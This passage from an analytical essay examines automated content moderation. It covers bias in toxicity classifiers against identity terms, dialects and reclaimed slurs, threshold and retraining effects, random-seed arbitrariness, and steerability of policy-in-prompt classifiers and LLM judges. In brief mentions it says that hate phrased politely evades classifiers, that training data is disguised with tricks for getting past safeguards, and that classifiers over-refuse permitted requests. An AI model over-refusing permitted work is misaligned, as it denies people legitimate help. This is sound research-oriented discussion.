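The researchers also looked for the words responsible for wrong verdicts. They hid different combinations of words in a misclassified sentence, sent each version to the service, and calculated how much each word contributed to the score on average. (This method, known as SHAP, needs so many queries that two of the services took two weeks of continuous requests.) When OpenAI's service flagged harmless sentences from one dataset, the words that raised the score most included "gay", "Muslim", "Christians" and "kill". For Google's service, 26 of the 50 most influential clusters of words named an identity.

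Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives from four of the services, but 6% of Perspective's. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may explain Perspective's lower share, although that share doesn't show how often Perspective makes this error. The two readers also judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, to be hateful, contrary to the datasets' labels.

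The companies don't publish their training data in full, so nobody outside them can confirm that skewed examples caused these errors. But a public dataset shows how they could have. In HateXplain, a collection of short human-written texts, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". A model trained on those sentences could get 85% of them right by flagging every one. It would have learned to flag the group's name, and its developers would have little reason to suspect this from its accuracy.

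### Dialect, drag and the people who label

Skewed examples explain less of the bias against African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the older evidence. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets of tweets and found a bias against the dialect in all five.

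Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. The words of the tweet hadn't changed, so part of the bias must have entered when people labelled the tweets. A rater who doesn't know the dialect may mistake an ordinary greeting between friends for an insult, and the classifier then learns that the greeting is offensive.

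Sabadin and colleagues describe research in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. A classifier trained on enough of their labels would wrongly flag Black users' posts and miss abuse aimed at them.

Raters without any such prejudice still often disagree, as the newspaper's annotators did about the villagers joke. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated.

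The cause of Perspective's penalty on dialect remains uncertain. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that outsiders can measure the penalty but can't trace it to the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update, so the measurements may not describe the version in use today.

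Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) found a similar problem when they ran Perspective on tweets by well-known American drag queens. It scored many of the performers as more toxic than white nationalists. The performers often traded insults in fun, which linguists call mock impoliteness and which helps people cope with real hostility. Perspective scored the insults without any information about who had written them or to whom. Such a classifier would detect far fewer insults in a white nationalist's formal argument for expelling his neighbours.

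*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than that comparison to giving a false-positive rate for queer speech. The researchers ran two classifiers on 3,405 sentences of queer slang from film subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, all of which their annotators had judged harmless. A classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had published flagged 7.81% of the sentences, and one built to detect implicit hate flagged 31.16%. The highest scores went to sentences with reclaimed slurs and to some with phrases that aren't slurs, such as "throw shade" and "drag family". Both phrases come from drag slang, which has its roots in Black and Latino communities, so their high scores may be another form of the penalty on dialect.

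### The same word from different speakers

A word can be an attack from one person and a joke or a complaint from another. Counter-speech, which answers hate to oppose it, often repeats the hateful words. Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. The written policy usually allows the comment in both cases, but a classifier that receives only the comment may lack the information to identify its purpose.

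In 2021, HateCheck tested two models built by Röttger and colleagues and two commercial services, including Perspective. As Sabadin and colleagues report, all four classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. They got about 18% to 40% of these cases right, and the commercial services did worst. Yet the same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. People often swear for emphasis, so training data contain many harmless examples, whereas reclaimed slurs are rarer and mostly used within particular communities. According to *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective did better than the researchers' own models on other tests and showed no systematic bias against particular groups.

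The 2024 audit found that the problem persisted in newer models. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of false positives on each of the five services. Reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10% on OpenAI's service and none on Google's or Perspective's, but other harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective's false positives, the highest share of any service.

Most of these studies assume that there is a right answer about whether a use of a reclaimed slur is hateful, and that members of the group could supply it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, using 100 posts for each of three slurs: the f-word (an insult for gay men), the n-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Six to nine people judged the posts for each slur, all of them members of a community that had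 reclaimed it. For each post, they said whether a moderation model should report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author didn't.

Agreement among the annotators was low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers generally regard 0.80 as high. When the annotators imagined an author from the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the slur. When they imagined an outsider, it ranged from -0.06 to 0.25. In one case, two annotators read the same post in opposite ways because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

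Perspective scores attacks on identity separately, and Chance and colleagues compared that score with the share of annotators who would report each post. The table gives the average gap between the two, so a smaller number means a closer match.

| Slur | Gap if the author belongs to the group | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

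For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the annotators' answers for an author who wasn't Black. All 100 posts scored at least 0.40, so a site using that threshold would have flagged every one, including a complaint from someone who hated being called the word. In practice, Perspective scored these posts as if the people who wrote them weren't Black. But its scores for the f-word were about equally far from both sets of answers, and its scores for the b-word, which is now common in advertising and brand names, were slightly closer to the answers for an author from the group it targets.

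These figures need some caution. They depend on treating Perspective's score as the proportion of people who would object to a post, which Hartmann and colleagues say it isn't. There were few annotators, and they were AI researchers, who aren't typical social media users. Chance and colleagues also chose posts that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic or not toxic. Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so the sample may leave out the posts that would get the least certain scores from a model like Perspective.

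Some of the largest gaps between Perspective's scores and the annotators' ratings came from context that the annotators could supply and the classifier lacked, rather than from community norms. Perspective gave a high toxicity score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because the writer used the British slang word for them. It also gave a high score to a post that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname.

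Missing context causes errors even in text without slurs. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) point out that platform policies and annotation guidelines often depend on the speaker's intent, which is very hard to detect in a short text. They give the example of ToxicBERT, a freely available classifier that flags "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat, though most people would know it isn't one.

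More context could also lead to more flags. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters who could see the surrounding conversation judged a higher proportion of comments toxic. A remark such as "Typical" may look harmless without the message it answers. For a classifier to account for who wrote a post, the platform would have to record or guess its users' race and sexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose that because it would support surveillance.

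### Hate without hateful words

Classifiers that react to certain words also tend to miss hate that avoids those words. The audit in *Lost in Moderation* included the datasets HateXplain, which consists of short, explicit texts, and ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written sentences that demean a group without slurs or swearing. One plainly racist sentence in ToxiGen ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race.

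| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, where rough language is common, and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones in ToxiGen, where it is rare. The other services followed the same pattern, except that Google's flagged many harmless texts in both datasets. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people as hateful, though half of the 400 were harmless.

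The table's 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen looks wrong. The audit gives its accuracy as 70.3%, which, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. ToxiGen is also partly synthetic, and the researchers disputed some of its labels. But miss rates ranged from 22% to 55% on a third dataset of real posts containing implicit hate and stereotypes, so the problem isn't confined to machine-written sentences.

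In the hateful ToxiGen texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. The services probably missed these texts because they had learned to associate pleasant words with harmless texts. That association holds for most texts, but someone can exploit it by insulting a group politely. The researchers also suspect that the training data contained too few examples of implicit hate, and too few attacks on Asian, Latino and disabled people, whom the services often failed to protect.

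Sabadin and colleagues argue that classifiers both flag harmless speech and miss polite hate because they judge a message by its wording rather than by what it does. In October 2026 they published tests of five freely available systems in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual successor. The systems ranged from a simple list of offensive words to recent guard models, which are language models trained to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The researchers run or advise a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this argument. Their data and code are public.

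In English, the newer models missed far less implicit hate. The word list missed 60.7% of it and a conventional toxicity classifier 42.1%, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard model from 2025, missed 8.6% and another guard model, PolyGuard, missed 0.7%. But the newer models still flagged many of the test's harmless sentences, which resembled hate in some way, for example because they quoted it or named a group. Qwen3Guard flagged 26.2% of them and PolyGuard 60.7%, which is more than the word list did. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the counter-speech and 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

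These results may understate the guard models' abilities, because their developers built them to screen chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, and a hate speech test falls outside that purpose. The results may also overstate the models' abilities, because HateCheck has been public since 2021 and its sentences may have been in the training data. Even so, native English speakers separated the hateful sentences from the harmless ones much more reliably than any of the systems did.

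The improvement also depended on the language. In an older test of Perspective, an insult that scored 0.97 in English scored 0.10 in Hindi. In the 2026 tests, the larger Qwen3Guard missed between 9% and 24% of implicit hate in nine of the languages, but 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, as many people type it online. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so judging it by false positives alone would suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best.

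## How far does the boundary move while the policy text stays the same?

An audit of a classifier shows where the boundary was when the researchers queried it. A month later the boundary may have moved, even though nobody has edited the policy, for example because the operator chose a new threshold or the supplier retrained the model. The boundary's position also depends partly on chance during training.

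### Raising the threshold

To use invented numbers, suppose a platform receives a million posts in a day, 10,000 of which violate its written policy. Its classifier scores every post, and the operator has to choose between a low and a high threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Allowed posts removed by mistake | 19,800 | 1,980 |
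| All removals | 28,800 | 7,980 |
| Wrongful share of removals | 69% | 25% |

With the low threshold, the system wrongly flags only 2% of the allowed posts, but there are 990,000 of them, so it wrongly removes 19,800. That is more than twice the number of correct removals, and 69% of all 28,800 removals. With the high threshold, it wrongly flags 0.2% of the allowed posts, or 1,980, which is 25% of its 7,980 removals.

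Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 17,820 non-violating posts and lets 3,000 more violating posts through, or about six posts spared for each additional violation missed. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for insults, but fewer would for death threats. A policy that only defines which posts are prohibited doesn't specify how to weigh the two kinds of error, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide.

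The share of removals that are wrongful also depends on how often people break the rule. If only 1,000 of the million posts violated the policy, the same classifier with the same low threshold would make 900 correct removals and 19,980 wrongful ones, so 96% of its removals would be mistakes. A community whose members seldom break the rule would therefore see mostly wrongful removals, even if the classifier were as accurate for them as for everyone else.

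In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would raise the thresholds for its filters. Until then, the filters had scanned for violations of any policy. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video that they would now focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed anything. He called this a tradeoff and admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

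According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, after raising thresholds, switching off automated systems that erred too often, and sometimes requiring several layers of review before a removal. The reduction later passed 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

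Meta found little change in the prevalence of most kinds of violating content. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

Meta counts its mistakes by having people label samples of its decisions, sometimes with two people per sample and a third to break ties, and it acknowledges that they can be wrong. The choice of denominator matters even more. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. In the invented example, the high threshold wrongly removes about 0.2% of all posts in a day, but those posts make up a quarter of that day's removals.

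Meta rewrote part of its policy in the same month, which makes the effect of the new thresholds hard to isolate. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta changed the section on hate speech to one on "hateful conduct" and removed its statement that such speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. Meta also added express permissions, including one that allows users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It continued to ban other slurs, Blackface and Holocaust denial (Fortune, 2025). The written rule therefore changed for some insults, while only the enforcement changed for content that the policy still prohibited.

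EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. The drop includes posts that the new text allows, prohibited posts that fell short of the new thresholds or that nobody reported, and mistaken removals that Meta avoided, but the totals don't separate them. The rewrite that Schneider describes concerns hate speech, yet Meta's actions against bullying and harassment also fell over the same period, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, so the changes in enforcement probably had a large effect of their own.

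### A different response for different targets

Facebook had made a quieter change in 2020, which became public because the Washington Post obtained internal documents. In *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) describe an overhaul that the company called the WoW Project, after "the worst of the worst". Facebook's policy banned attacks based on race, gender and other protected characteristics, whether or not the targeted group had historically suffered discrimination. "White people are stupid" counted as hate speech in the same way as a racist slur against a minority.

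The software applied this even-handed rule with lopsided results. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, the three derogatory terms that Facebook's automated systems removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". The systems also often deleted Black users' posts about discrimination, because such posts tend to criticise white people.

Engineers responded by scoring types of attack according to how much harm the company thought they did. "Gay people are disgusting" had a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". In the project's first phase, which the company announced to a small internal group in October 2020, the engineers classed contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans" as low-sensitivity, and the software stopped deleting them automatically. This reduced deletions by about 10,000 posts a day.

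Facebook still regarded the comments as hate speech, and users could still report them. Its spokeswoman, Sally Aldous, said the company had focused its technology on the hate speech that users and experts considered most serious. She also pointed to recent changes in the written policy, including bans on blackface and Holocaust denial. But the policy still treated "Men are pigs" and "Gay people are disgusting" equally after the software had begun to treat them differently.

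There is a good case for the change, and Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change, who reviewed the documents for the Post, said her organisation had demanded it for years. But Facebook was still doing what Fuller criticised in King Rex, who published one code and judged by another. A user who read the policy in November 2020 would have expected Facebook to delete a contemptuous post about men, and Holmes's bad man would have learned more by watching what happened to such posts. Some users were already doing that. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page, wrote "wipipo" because she had noticed that posts with the word "white" tended to disappear.

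### Retraining under the same name

When a newspaper uses an outside supplier's classifier, an update to the classifier can move the boundary even if the newspaper keeps the same policy and threshold. Perspective's users were in this position for years, because Jigsaw didn't announce every update and gave them no way to keep using an older version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's 0-to-1 scale and split each one into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. They published Perspective's scores in September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts with Perspective again.

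With a threshold of 0.50, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 the other way. Among the full sentences, the number scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity stayed essentially the same during this time.

Many of the changes were improvements. A sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Most of the sentences with the largest rises contained compound swearwords that the older model had apparently failed to recognise. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that were no longer scored as toxic, which suggests that Jigsaw's work to reduce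 the model's reactions to single words had some effect.

So retraining brought the boundary closer to the definition in many of these cases, as one would hope. But a site with a threshold of 0.80 would have blocked the football club in 2020 and published it in 2023, and neither the site's editors nor the club's supporters could have traced the difference to any decision about football. Perspective's users had no changelog to consult, whereas someone who wants to know why courts now treat a case differently can usually look for a new statute or an overruling judgment.

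The same updates disrupted research, because many researchers used Perspective to grade the output of language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 models by the share of their continuations that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM's maintainers scored each model only once, when they added it, so models added at different times had scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored texts in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The toxic share changed for only 13 models, mostly by small amounts, but this changed the rank of 24. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, improved from 35th place to 23rd with the same text.

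The scores changed even faster for a newer technique for making language models less toxic. One measure of its toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. They recommended that suppliers number their versions and that researchers rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's closure makes rescoring impossible and that nobody can now recover or check the old scores. They have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can at least continue to study how it rated them.

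### Chance in training

Even on the same data, training a classifier twice usually produces two different models, because training involves random choices. A number called the random seed determines those choices. The choice of seed is arbitrary, and changing it usually makes little difference to overall accuracy, but it can reverse the decision on a particular post.

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that give different verdicts on the same items. To state this formally, let h(x) be 1 if model h judges text x toxic and 0 if it doesn't, and let Err(h) be the share of training texts on which the model's verdict differs from the label. Take one model, h₀, as the reference. Another model counts as equally good if

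Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × Err(h₀),

where ε is a small tolerance. If ε is 0.016 and the reference model gets 10% of the texts wrong, a competitor may get up to 10.16% wrong. The models that pass this test form the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of one crime. There is predictive multiplicity if the set contains two models, h₁ and h₂, such that h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for at least one text x.

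A single such text would satisfy the definition, so the interesting question is how many there are. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on ToxiGen, the largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate. They changed only the seed, which determined the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 models that were about as good as a popular published classifier of the same design and tested them on texts from four datasets.

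For 34.2% of the texts, at least two of the 35 models gave conflicting verdicts. Gomez and colleagues call this share "arbitrariness". They also found that two models disagreed only 8.3% of the time, averaged over all pairs and all texts.

Suppose 5 of the 35 models judge a comment toxic and 30 don't. The comment counts fully towards arbitrariness, since at least two models conflict, but only 5 × 30 = 150 of the 595 possible pairs of models disagree, or 25%. A split of roughly this size was typical of the texts on which the models conflicted. The choice of seed matters a good deal to someone whose post is among them, though most seeds would give the same result for most such posts.

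Gomez and colleagues ran a second experiment with another model and comments that Jigsaw had published. They trained 20 versions and kept 16, which conflicted on 23.9% of the texts and had an average pairwise disagreement of 6.9%. The conflict rate is lower than in the first experiment partly because there were fewer models, and each added model can create new conflicts but can't remove any. Pairwise disagreement is therefore the safer figure for comparing the experiments.

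Both experiments probably overstate how often chance would decide the verdict on an ordinary comment, because the researchers chose datasets that others had designed to be hard for classifiers. On one, whose creators had written texts to fool models, the reference classifier was right only 58.1% of the time. All 35 models would presumably give the same verdict on an ordinary comment such as "The ferry was late again."

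In two further datasets that recorded each annotator's label, the models disagreed more often about texts that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed about some that every annotator had labeled the same way. In Hart's terms, chance affected cases in the core of the rule as well as in the penumbra. It also affected some subjects more than others. The models trained on ToxiGen gave conflicting verdicts on about 35% of the texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of those attacking women or men.

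Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip coins, and argue that such decisions violate the right to a procedure based on rules. The comparison fits in one respect: where equally good models conflict, neither the policy, the training data nor the accuracy figures can explain why a user's post came down, because all of these were the same for a model that would have left it up. But a coin-flipping judge might rule differently tomorrow, whereas a finished classifier of this kind gives the same text the same verdict until someone retrains it. Chance enters only during training, through the random seed, and the result then applies to every user who writes the same words. Someone who watched the classifier closely could learn to predict it, but couldn't tell which patterns in its decisions came from the seed.

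Nobody can detect this conflict by examining the deployed model alone, because finding it requires a second model for comparison. An operator who trains several models can combine their decisions by vote, which makes the outcome depend less on any one random seed. Other researchers see an opportunity in having many equally accurate models, because the operator can choose the one that treats groups most fairly without losing accuracy.

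### Another supplier, another concept of hate

Two classifiers from different companies differ in much more than their random seed. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with set phrases, most of them hateful and some neutral or friendly. They gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see which concept each model would apply by default.

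The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service. These averages alone don't show that Mistral's service was stricter, because a score of 0.60 may not mean the same thing on two systems. The services also use different thresholds. From the flags returned with the scores, Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flagged texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. OpenAI doesn't publish its threshold.

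The systems' scores varied least for attacks based on sexual orientation, gender and race, which written policies usually name. Hart would have expected human judges, too, to agree most where the rules are explicit. The scores varied most for attacks on interest groups, such as animal rights activists, and on people with a particular level of education. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's service and 0.417 on OpenAI's. Many policies don't protect people for their political opinions, so the lower score may fit such a policy better.

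The services disagreed on a matter of principle when scoring friendly sentences. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. When a sentence praised Black people but used a racial slur for them, Claude scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service between 0.018 and 0.142. Whether a slur is hateful in a compliment is open to debate, and a policy that simply bans hate speech doesn't settle it. A platform with such a policy would in effect adopt one view when it chose a supplier, perhaps for price or speed.

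The sentences were artificial, and companies have since replaced several of these models, but the problem remains. *xList-Hate*, a 2026 paper, reviews research on language models as moderators and concludes that the models don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

A language model may not even apply its own notion consistently. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, used nine recent models to judge texts for safety, toxicity and other qualities. The researchers repeated each identical request ten times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. They also added a meaningless 64-character string to the instructions and, in another test, swapped the order of two opposing arguments. None of this gave the model any new information about the text.

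Averaged over the three tests, the models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts, with Claude Opus 4.6 the steadiest and Grok-4.1 Reasoning the least steady. The rates were higher for some tasks. When the models labeled responses in the AEGIS safety dataset safe or unsafe, 9.0% of verdicts changed on identical repetition, 15.1% with the random string and 5.4% with the arguments reversed. For texts from ToxiGen, the figures were 5.1%, 8.3% and 2.8%.

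The researchers mostly picked borderline texts, so these rates would be lower in ordinary traffic. They also didn't test people under the same conditions, and a tired moderator might do worse. But the comparison with a coin-flipping judge fits these models better than it fits the classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained. Two users who post the same borderline sentence on the same afternoon, under the same policy and the same model, can get different verdicts. The boundary is therefore a range of sentences for which Holmes's lawyer could only estimate the odds of each verdict, even with a perfect record of past decisions.

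## Does a classifier that is given the policy follow it?

Perspective was trained on labelled comments, so Jigsaw's definition of toxicity could affect the scores only through the labellers. Developers have since tried to make classifiers follow a written policy more closely. Some have a language model write the training examples from a list of rules, while others give the classifier the policy along with every item it classifies. If either method worked perfectly, the newspaper's readers could find out what the software blocks by reading the policy.

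### Training examples written from rules

Anthropic trains classifiers from written rules to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the list of rules a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list has restricted categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse anything writes requests in each category and then writes answers to them. Other steps translate and reword these texts, and disguise some with known tricks for getting past safeguards.

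The model writes each text for a particular category, so nobody has to label it afterward. Anthropic adds a lot of harmless text and trains two classifiers on the combined set. One checks what the user asks. The other rescores Claude's answer after every word or part of a word, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

This method doesn't use annotators, whose habits and disagreements shaped Perspective. But the classifiers still learn from examples, so a change to the constitution has no effect until Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues say that anyone can read the constitution to see how the classifiers are meant to behave. How they actually behave also depends on which examples the language model wrote. If very few were about pest control, the classifier might flag a gardener's question as an attempt to make poison, even if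 the constitution permits it.

An early version of the system refused far too many requests. The improved one raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals per thousand requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, describes the increase as not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues considered this good enough for practical use, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the next version, says that refusals and computing requirements had limited the old one's use. In the new version, a lightweight check of Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a much lower refusal rate. These figures measure how often the system refuses requests, but not how many of the refused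 requests the constitution permitted, which one would need to know to compare the classifier's boundary with the text.

### The case for putting the policy in the prompt

A policy-in-prompt classifier should connect the written policy to its verdicts more directly. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model can "reliably interpret and enforce your own written standards". Suppose the newspaper adds a sentence to its policy that protects people who come from a particular region, and the islanders joke is removed the same afternoon. Nobody has relabelled or retrained anything, so the new sentence must have caused the change. Readers could see the text that the classifier received and call a verdict wrong if it departed from that text. OpenAI recommends this method for nuanced subjects and for platforms with too few examples to train a classifier, provided that speed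 matters less than quality.

The argument depends on steerability, which is how far a classifier's verdicts change when the policy text changes. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model, CoPE, for steerability. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, and four stricter or more lenient versions of each. For some subjects they also made small changes to the definitions, such as dropping one protected group, which gave them roughly 15 to 25 versions of those policies. They labelled the same texts under every version and trained the model on all the labels together.

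In such a dataset, the islanders joke might appear twice, labelled as a violation under a policy that protects regional groups and as allowed under one that doesn't. A model that ignores the policy has to give both copies the same verdict, so it can get only one of them right, even if it has learned what hate speech usually looks like.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy versions that they had kept out of its training. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of violations that the model finds):

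F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

CoPE had 89% precision and 93% recall for hate speech, which gives an F1 of 91%. The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, and with Google's ShieldGemma.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | not reported |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% |
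| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% |

ShieldGemma is a useful comparison to CoPE because both are built on the same family of base models. Operators can edit the policy in ShieldGemma's prompt, but Google trained it on a fixed set of harms, so OpenAI's guide classes it with the "prebaked" models. Chakrabarti and colleagues also tested it on subjects outside that set, such as toxicity, but left out the results because they were so poor. CoPE's higher scores suggest that training on contradictory policies helps. The test favours CoPE, though, because the policies that were new to it were variants of ones it had already seen. CoPE's makers also give no figures for violent threats or drug sales. On a public hate speech dataset with a policy from outside the project, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%.

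*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that uses a similar idea. It answers a yes-or-no question about a text or an image, such as whether the content promotes violence. In training, the same harmful text appeared with a question about the harm it contained and with one about a related harm, so the model couldn't succeed by answering "yes" for every harmful text. The researchers tested it on 52 detailed categories drawn up separately from the training categories. For a question about deliberate physical harm, for example, the correct answer was "yes" for a text about an assault and "no" for one about a kidnapping.

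Shieldstral's F1 on this test was 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, scored 94.1%. A model can get a high F1 without judging well when most of the correct answers are "yes". In a companion dataset that the researchers used during development, about 62% were "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 77%. Shieldstral's was 88.7%, about 12 points higher.

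OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a harder test, in which a model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if its verdicts were correct under all of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5. Under this scoring, even a fairly accurate model can get a low score. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time under each would be right under all five only 47% of the time. Still, both models gave most texts at least one incorrect verdict.

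### Changing the policy without changing the verdicts

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested steerability more directly in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They used 13 models as judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large Qwen3 model and three specialised safety models, one of which was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The largest of their own datasets contained 779 requests to chatbots in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They also used 194 English requests that mention events or slang from after July 2024, and 1,000 examples from a public benchmark.

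The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It treated neutral information about most of these subjects as safe. Annotators had recorded the subject and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy built from the same categories. They gave the judges two altered policies. One treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. The other treated any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources.

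With no policy at all, the judges' accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of their accuracy with the standard policy, which helped slightly at most. They had presumably learned a similar policy in training, since the major AI companies prohibit much the same things. They were like Hart's baby, who moves a bishop to a legal square without knowing the rules of chess. A correct verdict under the standard policy is therefore poor evidence that the judge used it.

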